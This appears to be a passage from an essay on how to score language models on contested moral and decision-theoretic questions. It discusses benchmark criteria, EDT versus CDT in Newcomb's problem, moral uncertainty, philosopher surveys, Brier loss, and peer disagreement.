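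The wording of criteria can greatly change scores. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examined 11,450 of the MoReBench criteria that are meant to be neutral. MoReBench's instructions require each criterion to describe something found in most good responses. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 rewrite the criteria that failed this requirement and Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes. This process altered 44% of the criteria and raised the mean score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3.

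Some of that rise may come from making the test too easy. Language models rewrote the criteria used to score other language models, and even the small Gemma 3 4B then scored 89. But some of the original criteria are faulty. The Himalayan list gives two points for identifying Alex as the strongest climber, when the story describes Alex only as the most reliable. The experts wrote the criteria for the five theories under similar instructions, and Zhu and Lazar didn't rewrite them, so faulty criteria may also have made the scores in the table too low.

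### Reconstructing a moral argument

An evaluator can also mark an answer against a short list of premises instead of a whole theory. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, built a benchmark from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. A language model extracted arguments from the articles, and a reviewer kept about two-thirds of them. One of the arguments runs roughly as follows:

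- **V1.** False belief is bad in itself, whether or not it causes pain.
- **V2.** Deceiving people and breaking promises cause false beliefs, or are attempts to.
- **V3.** Acts that cause something bad in itself are wrong unless something overrides this.
- **C.** So deception and promise-breaking are wrong even when they cause no pain or loss of pleasure.

A forward question gives the premises and asks for the conclusion, and a backward question does the reverse. A hedonist rejects V1 but can still tell whether a model has drawn the right conclusion from the premises.

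Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 on F1, where 1 is a perfect match with the key. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's claims that match the key, with recall, the share of the key's claims that the model gave. Suppose the key contains one conclusion and a model lists four, including the right one. Its recall is 1 but its precision is 0.25, so its F1 is 2 × (0.25 × 1)/(0.25 + 1) = 0.4.

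Models often lost marks by listing too many conclusions. Some split the conclusion above into one claim about deception and another about promises. The grader compared each half with the full conclusion, found no match and gave zero. When Kierans and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to supply, its score on backward questions rose from 0.51 to 0.66. They also tried several formats on five newer models, and each model scored between 0.65 and 0.68 with its best format.

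Nobody knows how well a human expert would do on this test, and the grading model agreed only moderately with a human grader. A more general worry about theory-relative scoring is that models may answer from memory. Removing the encyclopedia passage barely lowered the scores on forward questions, and often raised them. The arguments are well known, and the models could apparently reconstruct them without the passage.

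### Knowing a doctrine and judging well

If a model can answer from memory, a high score may show that it knows what philosophers have written but give little evidence of how well it judges. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader version of this problem, called the facsimile problem, in which a model may imitate reasoning without understanding.

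Some evidence suggests that good results on familiar cases can be misleading. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with non-experts and professional philosophers. The models generally did better than the non-experts on standard ethical vignettes. But on new scenarios that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, several models were significantly worse than people at picking out what mattered.

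Better items can answer part of the objection. Suppose the evaluator asks what EDT recommends when the large prize is $1,001 and the predictor is 99% accurate. A model that has memorized "EDT takes one box" will get this wrong, because EDT recommends taking both boxes in this case. The original questions in DTBench also make memorized answers less useful. MoReBench supplies the definition of each theory, so the model only has to apply it to the case.

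Applying a theory is a separate skill from stating it, so testing whether a model can define utilitarianism doesn't show whether it can reason consistently as a utilitarian. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, asked three small open models to reason as deontologists, utilitarians or virtue ethicists. They gave each model three variants of each scenario under the same theory, translated its answers into formal logic and looked for contradictions between them. The contradiction rate ranged from almost zero to 78%, depending on the theory and the scenario. The variants brought out slightly different moral tensions, so some of the apparent contradictions may be reasonable answers to different questions.

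But part of the objection stands, because naming the theory tells the model what to look for. A prompt about act utilitarianism directs the model's attention to everyone's welfare, while someone facing a real dilemma has to notice without being told that a person's welfare is at stake. Theory-relative scoring also can't test whether a model would choose a sensible theory to follow. A good score is evidence that the model can explain and apply the theories in a dispute, but not that it gives good advice.

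### The smoking lesion

Even a well-written item fails if a theory's supporters disagree about what the theory implies. In the smoking lesion problem, a standard example, a lesion causes both cancer and a disposition to smoke, but smoking itself doesn't cause cancer. CDT recommends that someone who enjoys smoking do it, since it does no harm. At first sight, EDT recommends against it, because smoking is evidence of having the lesion. *Newcomb's Paradox Explained*, an online forum post, leans toward the evidential answer in Newcomb's problem and the causal answer here, and asks readers to explain the difference.

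In the "tickle" defense of EDT, some philosophers argue that the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving (the tickle), which they can notice before they decide whether to smoke. For example, in an invented population of 200 people, half have the lesion. The craving affects 80 of the 100 people with the lesion and 20 of the 100 without it. Of the people with the craving, 90% smoke, compared with 10% of the others.

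| | Smokers who have the lesion | Non-smokers who have the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 74 of 100 (74%) | 26 of 100 (26%) |
| People with the craving | 72 of 90 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| People without the craving | 2 of 10 (20%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |

If someone can't tell whether she has the craving, smoking is evidence that she has the lesion, because smokers have it far more often than non-smokers. But if she knows she has the craving, she puts the chance of a lesion at 80% whether or not she smokes. Smoking then gives her no further evidence of cancer, so under EDT she can smoke for the pleasure of it.

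An answer key that lists "EDT recommends not smoking" as correct would therefore mark some informed defenders of EDT wrong. The evaluator can avoid much of this problem by specifying whether the agent knows about her craving. But a philosopher who thinks that rational agents must know their own desires may reply that EDT, as a theory of rational choice, isn't meant for an agent who doesn't know hers. Philosophers then disagree about what EDT implies too, so the evaluator should name the version of EDT or drop the item.

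The same issue affects the rewritten Newcomb item. Ellery Eells argued that EDT also recommends taking both boxes. His argument is a tickle defense in which the agent's own beliefs and desires take the place of the craving. If Eells had written the answer key, answer D would have lost both of its marks for EDT.

The evaluator also has to choose which theories to include. Oesterheld (2017), in *A comprehensive list of decision theories*, tries to catalog them all, including obscure and unpublished ones. Some theories combine parts of EDT and CDT. *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* describes one such hybrid, by the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood. It uses EDT's conditional probabilities but values each option by comparing its payoff in each state with the average payoff of the options in that state. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes beats the average by $500 whether the opaque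 box is full or empty, and taking one box falls $500 short. The hybrid therefore recommends taking both boxes, even though it uses the same probabilities as EDT.

If the answer key covers too few theories, an evaluator may mistake a consistent model for a confused one. The models in *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* took one box in Newcomb's problem but chose to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. Without the tickle defense, EDT recommends one-boxing and not smoking, while CDT recommends two-boxing and smoking, so the models' answers fit neither theory. They fit functional decision theory, which recommends one-boxing and smoking.

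### Acting when unsure which theory is true

An agent who is unsure which theory is right can know what each one recommends and still not know what to do. In *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, MacAskill (2016) proposes that decision theory should take this uncertainty into account. One way is to multiply each theory's valuation of an option by the agent's credence in that theory and add the results.

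Let *c* be the agent's credence in EDT and 1 − *c* her credence in CDT. By EDT's sums in Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is better by $990,000 − $11,000 = $979,000. By CDT's, it is worse by $1,000. So one-boxing comes out ahead when

979,000*c* > 1,000(1 − *c*), that is, when *c* > 1,000/980,000, or about 0.1%.

Under this rule, an agent who is 99.8% sure of CDT should still one-box. Answer B recommends taking both boxes and assigns one-boxing a credence of 0.05. If that reflects a 5% credence in EDT, the rule favors one-boxing by $48,950 to $950, which contradicts B's recommendation.

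In *The evidentialist's wager*, MacAskill and colleagues (2021) strengthen the argument for altruists. Suppose 1,000 altruists who always decide alike each face their own pair of boxes, and each cares equally about everyone's winnings. Under EDT, one agent's choice is evidence about all 1,000 choices, so one-boxing is better by $979 million. Under CDT, her choice still affects only her own $1,000. The threshold falls to about 0.0001%. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that with enough correlated agents, an altruist who is uncertain between the theories should act as EDT recommends. But their hedging principle applies only when the agent's credences in the two theories are not very different, so it does not support a threshold this low.

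In a 2016 paper, MacAskill used the same kind of uncertainty to argue *for* the causal approach. The two positions are compatible, because someone can think CDT is the better theory and still hedge toward EDT when much more is at stake if EDT is true.

### Can the stakes be compared?

The 0.1% threshold assumes that EDT's $979,000 and CDT's $1,000 are amounts of the same thing. Critics object that nothing defines such a comparison. EDT recommends the same choices if we multiply all its values by a positive constant *k*, so we can't infer from its recommendations how much weight its stakes should have next to CDT's. Multiplying EDT's values by *k* changes the threshold to 1,000/(1,000 + 979,000*k*).

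| Value of *k* | One-box if credence in EDT exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 1/979 | 50% |
| 1/97,900 | 99% |

In the middle row, the choice between the boxes is equally important under each theory, so the agent follows the theory she finds more probable. Answer B's choice to take both boxes would then be right.

The case for an exchange rate of *k* = 1 is fairly good for EDT and CDT, because both theories give a guaranteed $1,000 the same value and disagree only about which probabilities to use. A critic can still deny that this makes an error by EDT's standards 979 times as serious as an error by CDT's. The case for any particular exchange rate is much weaker in ethics, where a Kantian duty not to lie has no obvious equivalent in units of welfare. The interview *Moral uncertainty (Will MacAskill)* (Galef, 2017) covers this difficulty and a formal system intended to give reasonable advice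 even when theories are incomparable.

An evaluator therefore shouldn't put "one-box, because of the stakes" in the answer key as the neutral answer. But an item can ask what the rule recommends to someone with a 5% credence in EDT when *k* is 1, because that question has a correct answer and even a critic of the rule can grade responses to it.

Benchmark makers also weight theories whenever they average scores across them, sometimes by accident. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) scores human and model answers under each of three moral theories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beats Qwen 3.5 122B on deontology, 89.5 to 88.5, but loses on utilitarianism, 77.1 to 80.9, and on virtue, 81.4 to 83.2. Qwen leads on the overall average, 84.4 to 83.1. That average covers 14 criteria, five for deontology, five for virtue and four for utilitarianism, so utilitarianism counts for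 less only because it has fewer criteria.

### Thirteen views of consciousness

Theories are easier to combine when each gives a probability for the same claim, because their answers are already on the same scale. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to assess whether AI systems have subjective experience. The model contains 13 "stances", which range from scientific theories of consciousness to the informal view that a system is probably conscious if talking to it feels like talking to a person.

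The model starts from a probability of one in six that a system is conscious and updates it on up to 206 indicators, such as whether the system represents itself. For most indicators, experts estimate how likely the system is to have them. The model weights the evidence differently for each stance and calculates a separate probability for each. Shiller and colleagues then average these probabilities twice, once with equal weights and once weighted by how plausible 13 experts found each stance.

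| System | Range across stances | Equal weights | Expert weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.60 to 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Chickens | 0.20 to 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Language models of 2024 | 0.02 to 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot | At most 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

The choice of weights made little difference here, although the experts gave the most general biological view about three times the weight of a theory based on electromagnetic fields. The starting probability matters much more. Shiller and colleagues chose one in six partly because it makes differences between systems easy to see, and they warn readers not to conclude that language models have an 8% chance of being conscious. They put more trust in comparisons, such as that the evidence against consciousness is much weaker for language models than for ELIZA.

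The makers of a theory-relative benchmark could present their results in the same way, with a separate score for each theory and the weights used in any average. The average of 0.08 for language models, for instance, does not show that the evidence raised the probability of consciousness under four of the 13 stances. A reader who accepts one of those four can use its result instead of the average.

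## Scoring an answer against the spread of expert opinion

An evaluator who doesn't want to choose between theories can use distributional scoring, which keeps the original question about the boxes but replaces the verdict in the answer key with the share of experts on each side. If 44% of experts would take one box, a credence of 0.44 in one-boxing gets the best mark. The method needs a good poll of experts, which exists for Newcomb's problem.

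### What philosophers say about Newcomb's problem

In October and November 2020, the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the PhilPapers Survey. They invited 6,112 regular faculty members in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the UK and the US, and 1,573 philosophers working in other countries who published in English. Of these 7,685 people, 1,785 (about 23%) completed the survey.

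Everyone received the question "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?" According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 31% of the 1,071 people who answered accepted or leaned toward one box, 39% two boxes, and 31% gave some other answer. (The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because a few people endorsed both options.) The other 714 respondents skipped the question or said they didn't know the issue well enough, which is more than for any of the other 39 main questions.

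Decision theorists were much more united, and some other groups leaned the opposite way.

| Group | People | One box | Two boxes | One-boxers among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All philosophers, 2020 | 1,071 | 31% | 39% | 44% |
| Decision theorists, 2020 | 48 | 21% | 73% | 22% |
| Specialists in ancient Greek and Roman philosophy, 2020 | 17 | 41% | 29% | 58% |
| Philosophy undergraduates, 2009 | 217 | 18% | 16% | 53% |

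The specialists in ancient philosophy come from a narrower set of leading departments, and only seven of them favored one-boxing, against five for two-boxing. But one-boxing is also popular outside philosophy. Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein collected all the polls on the problem they could find. Professional philosophers mostly favored two-boxing, while other groups were usually closer to an even split and leaned toward one-boxing. Readers of LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss decision theory, favored one-boxing by a very large majority.

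Philosophers' views on Newcomb's problem hardly changed between 2009 and 2020. Bourget and Chalmers compared survey results from 99 leading departments in 2009 with those from 100 similar departments in 2020. One-boxing went from 21.3% to 20.1% and two-boxing from 31.4% to 31.2%. These figures are lower than those in the table because they include people who skipped the question. PhilPapers also calculates a "swing", which compares each answer's share with the average share of all the answers, to remove the effect of changes in how many people take a side. The swing toward two-boxing was half a percentage point, and it was zero among philosophers who took both surveys.

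The poll has some weaknesses as an answer key. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers accept two common complaints about the 2020 survey: the options were often neither exclusive nor exhaustive, and the questions favored certain philosophical traditions. The options for Newcomb's problem, one box and two boxes, exclude each other but don't cover every possible view. In 2009, 13% of respondents were undecided about the problem and 2% found the question too unclear to answer.

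The survey also didn't describe Newcomb's problem, so respondents had to remember it or imagine their own version, and some may have pictured different predictors. *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers 2013) defends such brief questions by arguing that longer ones would introduce new ambiguities. That may be true for a question like "free will?", but an evaluator can specify Newcomb's problem quite precisely and should poll experts on the same wording the models receive.

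The order of the questions can also affect the answers. The 2020 survey asked whether one should turn a runaway trolley away from five people and toward one, and whether one should push a man off a bridge to stop it. The share of philosophers who would turn the trolley differed by about 12 percentage points depending on which question came first. Bourget and Chalmers checked every pair of questions and found few similar effects.

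Low response rates seem to matter less here. Men and specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were more likely than others to respond, but correcting for gender and specialism raises the one-boxing share only from 44% to 45%.

### Predicting the poll and stating a credence

An evaluator can use the poll to ask a model either of two questions:

- What share of the philosophers who take a side on Newcomb's problem choose one box?
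- How likely is it that one-boxing is the rational choice?

One-boxers and two-boxers can both accept 44% as the correct answer to the question about philosophers, but the question about rationality has no answer that both can accept as correct. Someone could sensibly answer 44% to the first question and 95% to the second, just as a religious believer can know that most philosophers are atheists.

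Total variation distance is a convenient measure for scoring predictions. The evaluator takes the gap between the predicted and actual share for each option, adds up the gaps and divides by two. The result is 0 if the prediction is perfect and 1 if the predicted and actual answers don't overlap. Suppose a model predicts that 25% of respondents will choose one box in Newcomb's problem, 50% will choose two boxes and 25% will give other answers. If we count only people who chose a single option, the actual shares are 30.7%, 38.5% and 30.8%. The gaps are 5.7, 11.5 and 5.8 points, so the distance is 0.115.

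Assigning each option a third, with no knowledge of the subject, would do better, with a distance of about 0.05, because the experts happen to be spread almost evenly on this question. An evaluator therefore needs many questions, including some on which experts lean heavily to one side, and should compare each model's score with the score from an equal split.

Philosophers' own predictions provide another comparison. In 2009, Bourget and Chalmers also ran a "metasurvey", which asked people to predict the survey's results. They analyzed the predictions of 216 philosophers from the same leading departments, leaving out "other" answers. On Newcomb's problem, the average prediction was 60.0% for two boxes, and the actual figure was 59.6%. The average was this accurate because individual errors canceled out. The typical philosopher was off by 15.7 points, while a guess of 50% would have been off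 by only 9.6.

Across the survey's 21 questions with two options, the philosophers' predictions were off by an average of 16.5 points, according to the figures in Bourget and Chalmers. Guessing 50% every time would have been only slightly worse, with an average error of 17.4 points. A model could therefore beat the average philosopher at this task without understanding much philosophy.

A model could have memorized the published poll results. An evaluator can avoid this by running a new poll and keeping the results private until after the test. Predicting those results would make a good capability question, but it would test knowledge of philosophers more than skill at philosophy.

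### Brier loss with an expert as the outcome

Distributional scoring goes further and uses the poll to score a model's own credence. The usual measure is Brier loss, the squared difference between the credence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance gets a loss of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it stays dry.

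Brier loss is popular because it rewards honesty. A forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is 70% expects the lowest loss from reporting 70%. But the formula requires an outcome, and Newcomb's problem has none to put into it, because no event shows whether one-boxing is rational.

To get one, the evaluator can draw an expert at random from those who took a side. The outcome is 1 if the expert one-boxes and 0 if the expert two-boxes. Let *s* be the share of one-boxers and *c* the model's credence in one-boxing. The loss is (1 − *c*)² with probability *s* and *c*² with probability 1 − *s*, so the expected loss is:

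*s*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *s*)*c*² = (*c* − *s*)² + *s*(1 − *s*)

The model can't change *s*(1 − *s*), which depends only on how divided the experts are. The other term reaches its minimum of zero when *c* = *s*. So the model gets its best score by reporting the poll result as its belief.

Brier loss here rewards a model for honestly reporting how likely a randomly drawn philosopher is to one-box, which it may well put at 0.44. If the evaluator instead asks how likely one-boxing is to be rational but scores the answer the same way, a model that is sincerely 95% confident gets a loss of 0.503. It could reduce its loss to 0.247 by reporting the survey result instead of its own view.

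The four sample answers get the following losses.

| Answer | Credence in one-boxing | Loss against all philosophers (*s* = 0.444) | Loss against decision theorists (*s* = 0.223) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.503 | 0.702 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.402 | 0.203 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.271 | 0.315 |

When the answers are scored against the views of all philosophers, C scores best even though it gives no reasons, because its credence of 0.5 comes within 0.003 of the best possible score. D gives by far the fullest argument but scores slightly worse because it leans toward one-boxing. When the answers are scored against the views of decision theorists, B scores best, although its credence and argument have not changed.

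Total variation distance wouldn't change either ranking. With only two options, it is the gap between *c* and *s*, so the answer closest to the poll scores best on both measures.

An evaluator could also ignore stated credences, ask the model for a verdict 100 times and compare how often it one-boxes with the poll. This measures how often the model recommends one-boxing, which can differ from its credence. A model that is 60% confident in one-boxing may recommend it every time, just as someone who thinks rain is 60% likely may take an umbrella every time. Its recommendations would be 56 points away from the philosophers' 44%, although its credence is only 16 points away. An evaluator can't use the poll to decide whether a model's answers should vary as much as people's do, because that depends on what the model is for.

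### Which experts should count?

The answer with the closest credence always scores highest, so it is easy to work out which groups of experts would rank each sample answer first.

| One-boxers among the experts | Winner | A group in this range |
|---|---|---|
| Below 27.5% | B | Decision theorists in 2020 (22%) |
| 27.5% to 55% | C | All philosophers in 2020 (44%) |
| 55% to 77.5% | D | Readers who wrote to Martin Gardner in 1973 (71%) |
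| Above 77.5% | A | The seven language models in the informal test of early 2026 (100%) |

The models and Gardner's readers are clearly not a panel of experts on decision theory. But people can reasonably disagree about whether to use all philosophers or only decision theorists, and that choice determines whether B scores higher than C. An evaluator who picks the group has almost as much influence on the result as one who writes an ordinary answer key.

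Specialists are a natural choice because they know the arguments best, but there are so few of them that one person's answer could reverse a ranking of models, which a benchmark shouldn't allow. In the 2009 survey, only 27 decision theorists took a side, 19 for two boxes and 8 for one. That puts the one-boxing share at 30%, so C would beat B. If one of the eight had switched to two boxes, the share would have been 26% and B would have won.

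It is also unclear why specialists differ from other philosophers. Studying decision theory may reveal good reasons to two-box, or people who already find causal decision theory attractive may be more likely to specialize in it. This selection effect wouldn't need to be very strong to explain the difference. Suppose no philosopher ever changed sides, but two-boxers were 2.8 times as likely as one-boxers to become decision theorists. If 44% of all philosophers were one-boxers, 22% of decision theorists would be, which is what the survey found.

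Specialists' views can differ greatly from those of other philosophers. In 2020, 78% of philosophers of religion who took a side were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Few atheists would accept this as strong evidence that God exists, since religious people have an obvious reason to take up the subject. An atheist who rejects the specialists' verdict for this reason shouldn't accept the decision theorists' verdict without asking whether prior views also influenced who took up decision theory.

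We can't tell from the surveys how much each explanation contributes. Philosophers who took both surveys showed no overall swing, which is some evidence that they rarely change their minds about Newcomb's problem once they have a job. But that result covers all philosophers, not just decision theorists, and a decision theorist may have been persuaded by good arguments as a student. To find out, someone would have to poll students before and after they study decision theory and track who goes on to specialize.

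Until then, an evaluator who uses distributional scoring should report the model's score against several groups of experts. The choice of group doesn't matter much if the model does well against all of them, but it clearly matters on Newcomb's problem.

### The trouble with a majority label

A simpler method is to count the majority's answer as correct. Evaluators often do this when they test whether a model is calibrated, because the test requires marking each answer right or wrong. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time, and likewise at other confidence levels.

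Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that measuring calibration against the majority label is flawed when people inherently disagree about the label. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and on each one 56% of experts give one answer and 44% the other. A model that reports 56% confidence in the more popular answer every time matches the experts perfectly. But because that answer is always the majority label, the model is scored as right 100% of the time while only 56% confident, which makes it look badly underconfident. To look calibrated, it would have to report 100% confidence on questions that divide the experts almost evenly.

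Baan and colleagues demonstrate the problem on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which many people labeled the same pairs of sentences, and propose comparing a model with people on each item separately. Their measures capture three features of human judgments: how often people choose each label, how they rank the labels, and the entropy of their choices, which measures how spread out the choices are. With two options, entropy runs from 0 bits when everybody agrees to 1 bit when they split evenly. The survey of all philosophers has an entropy of 0.99 bits.

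We can apply simple versions of these comparisons to the four sample answers.

| Answer | Gap from the philosophers' 44% | Ranks two-boxing first, as philosophers do | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51 points | No | 0.29 bits |
| B | 39 points | Yes | 0.29 bits |
| C | 6 points | Tie | 1.00 bits |
| D | 16 points | No | 0.97 bits |

C is closest to the philosophers on frequency and entropy, but only B ranks the options as they do. Entropy can't separate A from B because it measures only how confident an answer is, not which side it takes. An evaluator who thinks that nobody should be very confident about Newcomb's problem could therefore use entropy to mark down A and B equally, without choosing between their verdicts. The evaluator would still have to defend the claim that disagreement among philosophers makes confidence unreasonable, which many philosophers would reject.

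### Looking for the surprisingly popular answer

All the methods so far treat the experts as interchangeable, but sometimes a minority knows something that the majority doesn't. In 2017, Drazen Prelec and colleagues proposed a way to find such cases. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) explains that the method then picks the answer whose actual share is higher than its average predicted share.

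A standard example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 80 out of 100 people say yes because Philadelphia is the Pennsylvanian city they have heard of. They expect 95% of people to agree. The other 20 say no because they know the capital is Harrisburg, but they realize this isn't widely known, so they expect 85% of people to say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 85% = 93%, which leaves 7% for "no". Since 20% of people say no, that answer is more popular than predicted, and the method correctly picks it.

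*Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) explains why this works when there are two possible states of the world. Each person receives a private signal, such as a memory of a geography lesson, and "no" signals are more common if the true answer is "no". Because people don't know for certain which state they are in, they predict a share of "no" signals between the share they would expect if the answer were "no" and the lower share they would expect if it were "yes". If the true answer is "no", the actual share is the higher of the two, so it exceeds the average prediction.

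The 2009 survey and metasurvey contain everything needed to try this on philosophy.

| Question | Answer | Average prediction | Actual share | The method picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes | 60.0% | 59.6% | One box |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes | 72.4% | 67.6% | No |
| Empiricism or rationalism? | Empiricism | 66.5% | 55.7% | Rationalism |
| Is aesthetic value subjective? | Yes | 67.7% | 45.7% | No |
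| Theism or atheism? | Atheism | 76.0% | 83.3% | Atheism |

On the first three questions, the method selects a minority answer. But one-boxing is surprisingly popular by only 0.4 points. About 490 philosophers took a side, so chance could easily move the actual share by a couple of points in either direction.

The larger gaps on other questions aren't much evidence about the truth either, because the method's assumptions don't fit philosophy well. It assumes that one answer is true, which is itself disputed for many of these questions. It also assumes that people differ because they have different private evidence. The people who know about Harrisburg have a fact that the others lack, but rationalists and empiricists have usually read the same arguments.

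A view might also be more popular than people expect for other reasons. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of researchers in natural language processing, borrows the idea of a metasurvey from philosophy and focuses on controversies where a field may misjudge its own views because of social media or a few dominant voices. If defenders of one view publish more often or argue more loudly, people will overestimate how many colleagues share it, and the opposing view will be surprisingly popular whether or not it is true.

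The method also assumes that people who hold a view expect it to be more common than other people do, and the metasurvey gives some reason to doubt this. Bourget and Chalmers found that, on average, philosophers underestimated support for their own views by 2.5 points and overestimated support for opposing views by 1.4. These figures don't refute the assumption, because they combine many questions, and everyone underestimated several of the most popular views, which have the most supporters. Still, an evaluator should check the assumption for each question before using the method.

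The surprisingly popular method is better suited to questions where a minority has specialist knowledge and the answer will eventually be known. For Newcomb's problem, the vote doesn't settle the matter, and the method replaces it with a difference of less than half a point.

### Simulated philosophers

Polling experts is slow, and many contested questions have never been polled. An evaluator might instead ask a language model to answer as experts would. *Tastes without distinction* (2026) explains that researchers often call this silicon sampling when they use it to simulate respondents in opinion surveys. If it worked well enough, it could supply a distribution of expert opinion for any question.

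*Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025) tested the idea on scientific realism, roughly the view that successful science describes the world as it really is. An earlier survey had asked 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science to rate, from 0 to 100, their agreement with 30 statements, including "Electrons exist" and "Our best physical theories are true or approximately true."

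For each participant, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera instructed OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to play a person with the same background. For a physicist, this included their field, years of experience and preference for theory or experiment. They chose this old model because OpenAI released it before the survey came out, so it couldn't have memorized the results.

| | Physicists | Philosophers of science |
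|---|---|---|
| Average gap between human and simulated mean ratings | 8.4 points | 8.9 points |
| Largest gap on any statement | 24.6 points | 21.4 points |
| Statements with a gap below 10 points | 21 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| How much larger the standard deviation of human ratings was, on average | 14.7 points | 12.2 points |

The average match is fairly good, especially for the physicists, given that their prompts didn't mention any philosophical views. The philosophers' prompts stated their position in the debate, such as "structural realism", which gave the model a large hint. The model also reproduced some differences between the groups. Real physicists were more inclined toward realism than real philosophers of science, and the simulated groups differed in the same direction, though by a smaller margin.

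But the average hides a large difference in how the ratings were spread. The simulated ratings clustered around a central value on most statements. The human ratings were either spread fairly evenly across the scale or bunched toward one end. Suppose half of a group of philosophers rate a statement at 10 and the other half at 90, while every simulated philosopher rates it at 50. Both groups have a mean of 50, so the gap between the means is zero. But the total variation distance is 1, the worst possible score, because no simulated philosopher gave a rating that any real philosopher gave.

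If a simulation replaces two opposing camps with moderates, a moderate answer like C will look more typical of experts than it is. This matters especially for contested questions, because the evaluator is trying to measure disagreement.

The simulated experts were also more consistent than real ones. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera measured how well each expert's ratings fit either realism or its main rival, instrumentalism, the view that theories are only tools for prediction. On a 50-point scale, the simulated physicists scored 7.7 points higher than the real ones, and the simulated philosophers scored 5.0 points higher. Real experts apparently hold more mixed views than the simulated ones. Individuals also sometimes matched their simulated counterparts poorly, even where the averages were close.

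A newer model might do better, but it would be harder to test, since it may have seen the survey results in training. Even an error of eight points, about the average here, can be too large for distributional scoring. The real one-boxing share among decision theorists is 22%, so B scores best of the four sample answers. If a simulation put the share at 30%, C would score best instead.

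## Whether a model should defer to experts who disagree

Distributional scoring takes marks off a model that is confident about one-boxing while philosophers are divided. This is fair only if the model should have moved its credence toward theirs. Epistemologists have debated the same question about people. They usually ask how a person should respond when a peer, someone equally well informed and equally good at reasoning about the question, disagrees. On conciliatory views the person should move toward the peer, while on steadfast views they need not. An evaluator can turn either view into a grading rule, but the two rules give very different marks.

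### Splitting a restaurant bill

The standard example comes from Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Five friends add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill and split it evenly. Two of them work out the shares in their heads. One is highly confident that everyone owes $43, and the other is just as confident that it is $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right half the time. Neither is unusually tired or has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen thinks the friend who got $43 should now consider $45 about equally likely.

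Christensen's principle is that people should judge who is more likely to be mistaken without relying on the reasoning in dispute. If the first friend argues that the other must have slipped because the shares are $43, she is relying on the disputed calculation, and the other friend could argue the same way from $45. The principle would still let the first friend dismiss an answer of $450, which is more than the whole bill. Comparing a share with the total is a far more reliable check than mental arithmetic, and the other friend evidently wouldn't have made it.

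In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) defends the equal weight view, on which a peer's conclusion counts for as much as one's own. Suppose two friends who initially consider each other equally good judges watch a long series of horse races and write down the winners. If one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right whenever they disagree, then after 100 disagreements she could expect to have been right about 70 times. She would be almost certain that she is the better judge, without having checked a single official result. Elga calls this absurd. The example is a strong argument against favoring an opinion just because it is one's own.

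Equal weight can allow more confidence in one answer than in the other. In Elga's full statement, someone's confidence that she is right should match how likely she would have considered herself to be right before working through the question, given the circumstances of the disagreement. Suppose she already believed that when she and her friend disagree in hot weather, the friend is the one who is wrong 80% of the time. If they then disagree on a hot day, she should be 80% confident that the friend is wrong.

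### Averaging credences or pooling odds

To grade by the equal weight view, an evaluator needs a number. Christensen thinks that peers should come close to splitting the difference between their credences. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in some claim and meets a peer at 0.2. There are two common ways to find the middle:

- **Averaging:** (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55.
- **Pooling the odds geometrically:** A credence of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1, and 0.2 is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The square root of 9 × 0.25 is 1.5, and odds of 1.5 to 1 are a credence of 0.6.

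The geometric method gives a higher figure because 0.9 is further from even odds than 0.2 is.

The two methods also respond differently to new evidence. Wilson (2010), in *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity*, objects that in Elga's framework, someone's final credence can depend on whether they take account of a peer before or after other evidence. Plain averaging has the same problem. If the model and its peer both learn something that they agree is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, the result can depend on whether the model averages before or after updating on it.

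| Method | Pool first, then update on the evidence | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Geometric pooling of odds | 0.86 | 0.86 |

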